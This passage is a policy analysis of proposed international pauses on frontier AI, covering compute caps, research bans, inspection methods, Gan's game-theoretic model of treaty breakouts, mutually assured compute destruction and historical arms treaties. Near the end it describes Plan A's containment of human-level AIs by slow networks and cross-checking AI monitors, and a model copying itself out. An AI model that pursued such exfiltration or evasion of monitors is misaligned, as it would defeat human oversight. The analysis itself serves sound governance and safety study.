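Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed under a cap of 8 H100s. That is half the number of chips that the draft agreement, which Barnett helped write, would let anyone keep unmonitored. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* equates the 8-chip cap to about 10²¹ FLOP in total, a tenth of the level at which a training run would need approval. Much algorithmic research could therefore continue without crossing any compute limit. However, the compute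 used for the more demanding innovations doubled every year, so future ones may be harder to develop on a few chips.

Researchers who find a promising idea also have to test it, and small experiments can mislead them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Some of the best ideas show little benefit until someone tries them at scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a decade of better algorithms may have produced a 22,000-fold efficiency gain for large models but only about a 20-fold gain for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

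That finding is more reassuring about tiny training runs than about the proposed limit. The paper's largest gains appear at around 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what the limit allows. Those gains are also extrapolated, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, to estimate the overall effect of a freeze on two milestones: an "automated coder", meaning an AI that can take over the coding in AI research, and superintelligence. The results below use Kokotajlo's assumptions about the inputs.

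| Growth in compute for training and experiments | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | About 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

A freeze in 2027 would leave about nine years before the automated coder arrives, while a freeze in 2029 would leave about one. The date matters because a freeze stops the supply of new chips but leaves existing ones running. By 2029 researchers would have many more chips and much less left to discover before the first milestone. No agreement is close enough to take effect at the start of 2027, so the 2029 case is the more useful guide.

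The project assumes, from surveys and interviews, that ten times as much compute for experiments makes researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Growth in compute would then account for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. After a freeze in 2027, algorithmic progress would slow gradually toward 30 percent of its normal pace, averaging perhaps 50 percent over the first dozen years.

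If a compute freeze halved the pace of research, a threefold yearly gain would become 1.7-fold, and the 5.7 years in the worked example would become 11.3. A strict pause might slow research further, because it would also stop companies from using most of their existing chips for experiments. But even 11 years is short for a pause meant to last decades.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The restricted research includes work on chips, on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for training a model across many scattered sites. Researchers could still work on systems for particular jobs, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, as long as the work did not advance general abilities.

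A new international office would sort restricted research into controlled work, which inspectors would monitor, and prohibited work. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research, or supply tools for it. The office could redraw these categories as the field changed and extend them to approaches other than today's machine learning.

General research would be hard to separate from specialized research. A method that trains a medical model on half the data might do the same for a general one, and nobody may know until someone tries. Improvements in data would also be hard to restrict. Epoch AI thinks data may explain most recent software progress, but governments can hardly forbid people to write clearer textbooks or collect harder mathematics problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests limiting how much AI-written text developers may train on, or which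 subjects their data may cover.

Nuclear research is the main precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But AI research may be harder to restrict, because much of the relevant knowledge is already public and a researcher may need only 8 chips to test an idea, whereas a nuclear physicist needs uranium or plutonium to build a bomb.

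### How inspectors would check

Monitoring people is more practical than it sounds, because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Tens of millions may know the basics, but most could not improve on the best methods.

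Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, with someone from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. Governments would track where these people worked and could place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Governments might also have to find the researchers new jobs. An international center founded in 1994 did this for former Soviet nuclear scientists so they would not sell their skills.

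Whistleblowers would get anonymous channels, protection from retaliation and asylum for their families. Any contract that forbade them to speak would be void. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes paying them too, and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

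That paper catalogs 28 methods in all. It rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects. For known organizations, it favors automated checks, such as an AI that reads a company's code and reports only suspected violations, so inspectors need not see the rest. It casts doubt on polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable, although even a weak signal might justify a closer look.

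One method uses the chip controls described earlier. A secret team could discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but to get the full benefit it would want a large data center, and most of those would be under inspection. Inspectors could require approval of the training code used there and reject undeclared methods. The team would then have to train in secret as well, which takes far more chips than the discovery did.

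The ban would also discourage people whom inspectors never reach. Most researchers want legal, well-paid work, and investors would not fund illegal research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but describes this estimate as speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 percent would stretch the 5.7 years in the example to 57. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers in large communities duplicate a lot of each other's work, so losing some of them would do little to slow progress.

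The methods are weakest against a government that cheats. It can keep researchers away from interviews, punish whistleblowers, and give its project a plausible cover. Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs consensus on the executive council. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, but no member has ever demanded one.

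A few people working on an approach that needs little computing power might leave no trace that an intelligence agency would recognize. They would be unlikely to succeed, but the agreement would offer no good defense if they did.

### When AI systems do the research

Nearly all of these checks depend on research needing people. Once an AI can do the work, which may be soon if the employees behind July's pacing letter are right, a secret project needs only the model and enough chips to run it. It doesn't have to recruit any of the 5,000 researchers whom governments are watching, and it has far fewer employees who might reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore treats secret data centers as the hardest problem.

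A hidden project would have a roughly fixed stock of chips, so it matters whether AI research can keep speeding up without more of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this question and finds that two things have to improve quickly enough:

- AI systems must take over more kinds of research tasks. Otherwise, the tasks that only humans can do hold everything else up.
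- They must also get more work out of each chip. Otherwise, the number of automated researchers stays the same while new ideas become harder to find.

On Tadepalli's estimates, the first condition looks likely to hold and the second is borderline. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and a self-sustaining acceleration requires a factor slightly above 2. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the result depends heavily on a rate of progress that nobody has measured well.

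The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which would be the scarcest resource in a secret data center. For that reason, Epoch AI thinks a runaway acceleration probably would not happen, but it does not rule one out. A government planning a long pause could not safely assume that a hidden project would stall.

It would be much easier to keep such models from existing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests, for example, that code make up no more than 5 percent of the training data for new models, and that models score below a set level on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish the full extent of a model's abilities, and these rules come too late for models that companies have already trained. Governments would have to guard the parameters of those models against theft and control how people used the models. Users could disguise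 forbidden research, just as they now get around other restrictions.

Automating research would make it easier to monitor, because reading everything an AI writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes. But inspectors could do this only on chips they know about.

### When enforcement would reach home computers

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to exempt ordinary computers. To give the same protection, it would have to fall as fast as efficiency improves. The table assumes that a powerful gaming computer is a fifth as fast as an H100.

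| Years until | Efficiency triples each year | Improves 6 times | Improves 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit has to fall from 16 H100s to one | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| The limit has to fall to one gaming computer | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| One gaming computer could match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model after a year of training | 10.3 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Enforcement would have to extend to consumer hardware somewhere between the second and third rows. In the second row, a home computer can do what the treaty originally stopped 16 H100s from doing. Preventing that would be a precaution, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is probably not dangerous today. In the third row, anyone with a good gaming computer could train a model as capable as the example's frontier model. If a dangerous model needs ten times as much computation as that one, the third row would be reached about two years later at the threefold rate.

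These times are probably underestimates for an effective pause. Home computers lack the memory to train very large models, and algorithms seem to improve less at small scales. If a freeze halved the pace of research, the 10.3 years would become about 21. Better chips would shorten the times, which is another reason to restrict chip research. Even with slower research, a pause of several decades would have to cut algorithmic progress to a small fraction of its present rate or eventually deal with home computers.

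Rules allowing only approved models would be hard to enforce in people's homes, because inspectors can visit a few thousand data centers but not every house. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says has a poor record.

### The civil liberties objection

Opponents can therefore argue that a long pause leads toward a surveillance state. It would begin with officials questioning scientists about their work and tracking their jobs. Teaching or publishing certain mathematics could become a crime, with penalties that Scher and colleagues say may need to be severe. They also suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If research continued anyway, officials would have a reason to inspect private computers. A government could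 use the same powers against dissidents, and officials able to redefine which research is forbidden could ban work merely because they dislike it.

Some of this may be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled on whether blocking publication violated free speech. Cryptography is a worse precedent for supporters of the ban, because until 1996 the US government used arms-export rules to restrict a technology that banks and shops now rely on.

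Scher and colleagues reply that racing to build superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight and more power than any government has had. They note that democracies already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret. Narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries could reduce the risk of abuse.

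The comparison with superintelligence is a strong argument for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close. It is a weaker argument for powers that would last for decades, because the officials who inherit them may be less restrained than the people who created them. Control by several countries would not guarantee respect for civil liberties, since China would be one of the two main enforcers.

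A research ban is meant to prevent the most intrusive kind of surveillance, which is watching everyone who owns a computer. Watching several thousand specialists, most of whom work for a few companies, intrudes much less. Governments could also start with the less intrusive methods. Protecting whistleblowers threatens hardly anyone's privacy, and an automated review of company code can be designed to reveal only violations.

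That reply depends on the ban working. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that such monitoring would be morally undesirable anyway. By their own standards, either the pause would have to end or research would have to nearly stop before a home computer became powerful enough to matter.

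## Responding to cheating before it succeeds

Finding a violation deters cheating only if the other side still has time to act on it. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, US officials studying how to verify the START nuclear treaty in 1989 treated three jobs as separate: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

In that paper, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan gives an example in which inspectors catch a cheat and the agreement fails anyway. Two countries pause when one is six months ahead of the other. A year later the follower secretly resumes development, and it needs 8.6 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. The table compares inspectors who take ten months to notice, as in Gan's example, with faster ones. The dates of the leader's response are illustrative.

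| Months since the breakout began | Inspectors need 4 months | Inspectors need 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The follower secretly resumes development | The follower secretly resumes development |
| 4 | Inspectors find evidence, and the response window opens | Nobody has noticed |
| 6 | The leader decides to respond | Nobody has noticed |
| 8 | The leader is developing again | Nobody has noticed |
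| 8.6 | The follower reaches the old frontier, but the leader has started to move on | The follower takes the lead |
| 10 | The race continues in the open | Inspectors find evidence, too late |

With faster inspectors, the response window lasts 4.6 months, of which the leader needs four. Ten months would have been fast enough at the start of the pause, when the follower needed a year to catch up.

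### How long cooperation lasts in Gan's model

Gan asks how long two self-interested governments would keep such an agreement. In the model, the pause begins once AI can do the engineering work of AI research, which is somewhat beyond today's systems. From there, full-speed development would take 18 months to produce AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11 percent of the gap each month and provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but there is less to copy as the gap narrows. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

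Both countries' compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A later breakout therefore moves faster, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

Each government receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheat receives 3.2 and the other receives 0.6. If the cheating is caught in time, both race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating has an average payoff of 3.2 − 2.2p, which is less than the 2.5 from pausing when p is above about 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss two out of three attempts.

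Neither government will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, that buys enough monitoring to expose a breakout after 18 months on average. Monitoring at this level takes 6.9 months to reach the 32 percent chance of detection needed to deter cheating. The agreement therefore works only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

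| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
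| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Cooperation never starts |

Joint safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which makes governments less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. The model stops applying at month 31.8, because a later breakout could not succeed before the example's 36-month pause ended. In a longer pause with cheap monitoring, Gan's equations imply that cooperation would fail after about three years.

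These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values the model puts on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. The model covers a single round of decisions, so it leaves out the trust that repeated renewals might build and the damage that false alarms might do. Still, every date in the table falls before the three-year mark, while Plan A's halt would last five years and the one Scher and colleagues propose may need to last decades.

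Deterrence in the model also gives weak protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries adopted the most monitoring they would accept, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. Those odds might be tolerable for a trade agreement, but not when one successful breakout could kill everyone.

### Would halting chip production stop the clock?

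In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so halting chip production would stop the shrinking. If compute stopped growing on the first day, the model's equations imply that the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, and would still need about 15 months ten years later.

However, algorithms would still improve. The next table extends Gan's equations to slower growth, treating a gain in efficiency as an equal gain in compute. The calculation is rough and keeps the 6.9-month minimum throughout.

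| Yearly growth in effective compute | What it represents | Time until catch-up takes less than 6.9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Gan's assumption | 1.6 years |
| 2.6-fold | Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth in world capacity | About 2.4 years |
| 1.7-fold | No new chips, and algorithms improve at half the threefold yearly rate | About 4.5 years |
| 1.1-fold | No new chips, and algorithms improve at a tenth of that rate | About 24 years |
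| None | No new chips or better algorithms | Never |

Halting chip production would nearly triple the life of the agreement in Gan's example. For the agreement to last decades, a research ban would also have to stop most algorithmic progress.

A hardwired pause would also make it harder to respond to cheating. The leader in Gan's model answers a breakout by resuming development, which requires training chips. A country that had replaced its training chips with inference-only ones might need years to build more training chips, and in the model each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could keep some training chips in reserve, perhaps in the "scientific preserves", but a country could also use a reserve large enough to answer a breakout to start its own.

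### Why *AI 2040* allows more than ten years

Scott Alexander gives a far more reassuring estimate in Astral Codex Ten, based on the *AI 2040* scenario. If China hid the 1.5 percent of its chips that inspectors might miss and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Much of the difference comes from the number of chips. Gan's follower resumes its whole program with all its compute, while the cheat in *AI 2040* has only the chips it managed to hide. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, 1.5 percent of the chips gives about 12 percent of the speed. A follower with a fixed hidden stock of that size would need nearly three years to reach the frozen frontier under Gan's equations.

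The cheat also has to get further in *AI 2040* to succeed. Gan counts a breakout as a success once the follower passes the frozen frontier, assuming that even a temporary lead is valuable. Alexander's estimate covers the time until the cheat has an advantage that nobody can answer. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower passes the frozen frontier, but the leader is still the first to reach AI better than any human scientist, in month 39.6. If only that achievement is decisive, the follower has gained nothing by cheating.

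Finally, a covert project under Plan A is trying to catch up with companies that are still allowed to advance. Those companies advance by adding chips, which the project cannot copy, while governments restrict new algorithms, which it can copy. The plan also starts about a year before AI takes over the coding in AI research, and members of the AI Futures Project say covert projects would be much more worrying if the plan started later.

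The ten-year figure is therefore a better guide to a small hidden project, and Gan's dates are a better guide to a government that restarts its main data centers. But inspectors at those data centers should notice a restart within weeks, whereas the most monitoring that governments in Gan's analysis will pay for takes 18 months on average to do so. If the inspections worked as designed, cooperation could probably last beyond month 18.9. The ten-year figure is probably too long for a full pause, because a hidden project would have a fixed target to pass and because the figure depends on few better algorithms leaking.

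### Setting limits by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which later collapsed, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A proposal written shortly before September's summit between Trump and Xi would create a similar margin for AI. Governments would decide which capabilities are gravely dangerous, such as fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological attacks. They would limit permitted systems enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to turn one into a dangerous system.

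The limit has to be well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, because AI speeds up its own development. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than going from 60 to 80. A system at 80 percent could be harmless in itself, yet inspectors could have too little time to catch someone building on it.

The target of two to three years includes a margin for error. The proposal's author thinks slow-moving governments need at least a year to react, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. Governments could also adjust the limits as conditions changed. If a leaked algorithm made training 20 percent more efficient, for example, governments could withdraw the strongest permitted model or reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

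Basing limits on breakout time makes sense because a pause fails if a cheater succeeds before others can respond, whatever the size of the training runs. But breakout time is much harder to calculate for AI than it was for Iran's nuclear program. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and having half the uranium for a bomb did not make the other half easier to enrich. Progress in AI could speed up further progress, and central estimates of algorithmic progress alone range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

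The rule would also require more than a pause if it were applied today. The author believes fully autonomous self-improvement may be only one to two years away, so current models already break the rule. The suggested remedy is to destroy the parameters of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. Companies would lose their best products, and a government could hardly prove that it had kept no copy. Deletion also could not set anyone back beyond the level of the best open models, which people have already downloaded and which the author estimates are only six to eight months behind the leaders.

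### Which threats are believable?

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes increasingly severe responses to countries that break the rules or refuse to join. The first is closer inspections, as in Iran, followed by export controls, sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, as with North Korea. Governments could also target smuggling rings directly. The last resort is to destroy AI infrastructure. The table adds resumed development, the response in Gan's model, and includes a rough judgment of how each measure would work against the United States or China.

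| Response | Time to take effect | Main weakness against a nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and closer inspections | Weeks to months | The accused government can stall |
| Sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes | Often years | They also hurt whoever imposes them on a large economy |
| Cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment | Months to years | The cheat keeps the chips it already has |
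| Resuming development | Months, if training chips are available | It restarts the race |
| Sabotage and cyberattacks | Days to months | The target can repair the damage or retaliate |
| Airstrikes on data centers | Hours | They could start a nuclear war, and cannot hit a site nobody has found |

Sanctions and export cut-offs would be too slow to stop a breakout that takes less than a year. Threatening them in advance makes more sense, since a government may not want to risk years of isolation for a project that could fail.

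Resuming development is the easiest threat to believe, because it requires no violence and helps the country that carries it out. In Gan's example, which assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. Gan also tries 80 percent, the figure in the model's own scenario for a race from the start of the pause. At that level the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

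A government that takes the danger very seriously cannot convincingly threaten to race, but it could more convincingly threaten to use force. Scher and colleagues include that threat in their draft agreement. Members would agree not to obstruct reasonable "Protective Actions" against a state trying to build superintelligence. These could include narrowly targeted airstrikes after all diplomacy had failed, and members would review each action for abuse. Similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues prefer to make them explicit, partly to deter leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them.

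Countries have used force this way before, but only against weaker ones. Scher cites Stuxnet, the US and Israeli cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A US threat to bomb a data center in China would work only if Beijing believed that the United States would risk nuclear war over a project whose purpose might still be in doubt. Leaders convinced that the project could kill everyone might take that risk. But a government that cheats probably doesn't believe the danger is that great, so it might assume its rival was bluffing, or treat a strike as the start of an ordinary war.

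A threat of sabotage is more believable than a threat of open attack, because sabotage is less likely to start a war and the attacker can deny it. Some strategists expect this threat to deter a race even without a treaty, since any state that felt threatened could try to ruin a rival's training runs. Sabotage would work best against large sites connected to outside networks. Small, isolated projects would be harder to sabotage, and inspectors are also most likely to miss them.

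### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040* tries to make the threat of destroying data centers credible by arranging for it in advance. The United States puts its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's military, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If either country breaks the deal, the other can stop sending the messages and destroy the data centers without attacking the cheater's home territory. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

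Plan A allows compute to keep growing. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, argues that the accumulated compute would make the deal's collapse much more dangerous than never having had a deal. On his reading of the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat could also use every algorithm that the agreement had published but banned.

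At that speed, the cheating country could win before anyone decided how to respond. Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation within days. He also doubts that the other side could destroy the data centers before the cheating country disabled the shutdown devices and sent troops to defend the sites. The arrangement would also be harder to manage once a third power caught up. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centers, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

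His greatest worry is that leaders would not go through with punishing a cheat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here the same fear would discourage a government from enforcing the pause. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers but would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then might make up most of the economy.

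China would also weaken its own position. Under Plan A it would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. After mutual destruction, each country would be left with chips stored from before the deal, and China would have about a tenth as much as the United States.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centers whenever they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. That might make the threat believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. Governments would also be trusting AI with a military decision, even though the pause is meant to keep them from trusting AI too soon.

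Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan includes almost nothing on how the two governments would settle disputes over permitted uses without resorting to destruction. Most disputes would probably be about unclear cases, such as whether a new training method is too dangerous. A government whose only strong response is to wreck both economies would likely tolerate many small violations.

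Davidson leans toward the opposite approach: stop building chips and factories, and let capability rise slowly through better software. The main drawbacks are that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and that improving models with more chips is probably safer. But governments that begin without new chips can add them later. If they build data centers first and then find they cannot verify the agreement, they will have to persuade the owners to destroy the data centers.

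## Making the agreement last for decades

A pause can end without anyone cheating, because a government may stop wanting it. The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. A thirty-year pause would have to survive at least seven American presidential elections and whatever changed in China.

### How earlier restraints fared

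The table lists eight earlier attempts to refrain from something governments or scientists knew how to do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) analyzes the terms of most of the treaties among them.

| Restraint | Start, and end or current state | What members gave up | How others checked | Why it held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 to 1936 | Most new battleships, and fleets above fixed ratios | Members announced new ships; no inspections | It saved money, but Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States |
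| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force since 1970; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Nuclear weapons, for all but five members | International inspections of nuclear sites | Most members had no need of a bomb or relied on an ally's, and could still have nuclear power |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force since 1975 | Germ weapons | No inspectors | Armies found the weapons hard to control; Moscow secretly kept a large program |
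| START and New START | 1994 to 2009, and 2011 to 2026 | Long-range nuclear weapons above a ceiling | Inspections, data exchanges, satellites | Each side kept enough to deter the other, until relations broke down over Ukraine |
| Iran nuclear deal | In effect from 2016; the United States left in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 | Most of Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges | Inspectors, cameras and continuous monitors | A new American president thought the terms too weak |
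| Montreal Protocol | In force since 1989 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports, trade controls, air sampling | Industry had substitutes, and rich countries helped poor ones pay for them |
| Whaling moratorium | In effect since 1986; Japan left in 2019 | Commercial whaling | Mostly national catch reports | The industry was already shrinking; Norway objected and still hunts |
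| Limits on human germline editing | National laws and a European convention of 1997; no global treaty | Children with edited genes that they can pass on | Licenses, ethics committees, other scientists | There was little demand; China jailed the scientist behind the first known births, in 2018 |

Most of the treaties in which the leading military powers limited the weapons they might use against each other have ended. Two that are not in the table are the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defenses and lasted 30 years, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which lasted 31. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) notes that some strategists came to see these two as too constraining, and that over the last 20 years the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated many arms treaties.

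Thirty years is therefore possible between rivals, but it is near the top of the range. A pause would also be harder to keep than those treaties were, because a single hidden AI project might give one side a decisive advantage. New START allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads, so hiding a few dozen more would have gained little.

New START did not last despite good verification, which included 328 inspections and about 25,000 notifications by International Intrigue's count. Friedman offers a general explanation in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can reveal whether a state is breaking a rule, but it can't give that state a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders, its technology and the balance of power change.

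A treaty can also remain in force while a member violates it. No country has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union violated it for most of two decades, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted it. Violations of the Montreal Protocol are easier to detect because the banned gases drift away from the factory. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was again producing one of these gases, and traced much of it to eastern China, where production then fell. A secret AI training run would be harder to detect because it releases no comparable evidence.

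None of the eight restrained anything as profitable and as militarily useful as AI. Nuclear warheads are useful to governments, but no company sells them to the public, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not restrict nuclear electricity, the profitable part of the technology. The ozone-destroying chemicals were profitable, but they made up a small share of their main producers' sales, and the same companies could sell the replacements. The nearest match is probably the Washington treaty, since battleships were the most important weapons of their day and shipyards made money from them. But the governments that accepted its limits were paying for the ships, so the treaty cut their spending, whereas a pause in AI would slow economic growth and reduce governments' tax revenue.

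The comparison looks better if leaders are frightened enough. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that beliefs like this explain why states later accepted nuclear inspections that they would otherwise have found expensive and intrusive. He assumes that governments signing an AI agreement would be about as worried. But later leaders would have to share that fear, and a successful pause would remove the most visible reason for it.

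### A complete halt or managed progress

Supporters of an agreement disagree about how to use the time it provides. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run complete halt, which it calls Plan S, would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. It therefore prefers Plan A, which would allow managed progress and use better AI to work on alignment.

The project doesn't expect Plan A to be very stable either. According to Friedman, its own analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. The argument for Plan A is that the world would be better prepared whenever the deal collapsed. Scott Alexander gives another reason for haste in Astral Codex Ten. A delay lowers the danger from AI, but the cumulative risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other things that AI might help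 prevent keeps growing. He thinks waiting would eventually add more risk than it removes, though not for decades.

MIRI reaches the opposite conclusion. Its *Summary* describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finds the risk acceptable in only one, where governments build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long halt. The main reason for stopping early, according to Scher, is that nobody knows where the line is, so developers who try to go right up to it may cross it before they know where it is. MIRI set out this position before Plan A appeared in July 2026. Its *Announcing* (2026), published at the end of June, asked readers to press their political representatives for an international halt.

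Supporters of a halt also doubt that AI can do the work Plan A needs from it. They think any system able to solve the hard parts of alignment would already be too capable to trust, and that weaker systems would be little help.

Plan A would guard its top-human-level AIs so well that they would not need to be trustworthy. They would run in data centers with network connections so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and alert human monitors to anything suspicious, and guards would search people for storage devices. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence. Supporters of Plan A object that a research ban would slow alignment work, because researchers would be stuck studying old models with little computing power.

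Supporters of a halt reply that it does not rule out managed progress later. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the executive council change the rules once someone had a convincing case that further development was safe. Scher and colleagues also grant that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they ask governments to prepare for a longer one in case five years are not enough. The AI Futures Project partly agrees, and thinks the best versions of Plan S would stop first, spend several years planning, and then resume.

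So the two camps disagree less about the end goal than about whether to make AI more capable before or after learning how to align it. To estimate roughly how much depends on the agreement's stability, suppose that managed progress solves alignment in 11 years (Plan A runs from 2029 to 2040), that a complete halt takes 30, and that a collapse before alignment is solved would be equally disastrous in both cases.

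| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 11 years | Chance of lasting 30 years | Managed progress is the better bet if it adds less than this chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 percent, matching the 48 percent estimate for Plan A | 49 percent | 14 percent | 71 percent |
| 3.8 percent, the rate at which four major arms treaties ended | 65 percent | 31 percent | 52 percent |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent | 17 percent |

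The second row counts START and New START as one agreement and adds the Washington, ABM and INF treaties, which makes four endings in about 105 years. It leaves out arms treaties still in force, so it probably overstates how often such treaties end.

On these numbers, the case for managed progress looks strong unless the agreement is very stable. But the calculation is biased toward Plan A in two ways. It assumes that AI systems will solve alignment on schedule, which MIRI doubts. It also assigns no value to a halt that lasts twenty years and then fails, although twenty years of safety research and of people staying alive are worth a great deal.

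Someone should lean toward a complete halt the more they believe that:

- the agreement can last for decades;
- guards and monitors cannot contain AI at the level of the best human experts;
- such AI would not speed up alignment research much, or would corrupt it;
- a collapse would be worse after years of building chips and stronger models, as Forethought argues in its "dry tinder" critique of Plan A.

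### Terms for ending the pause

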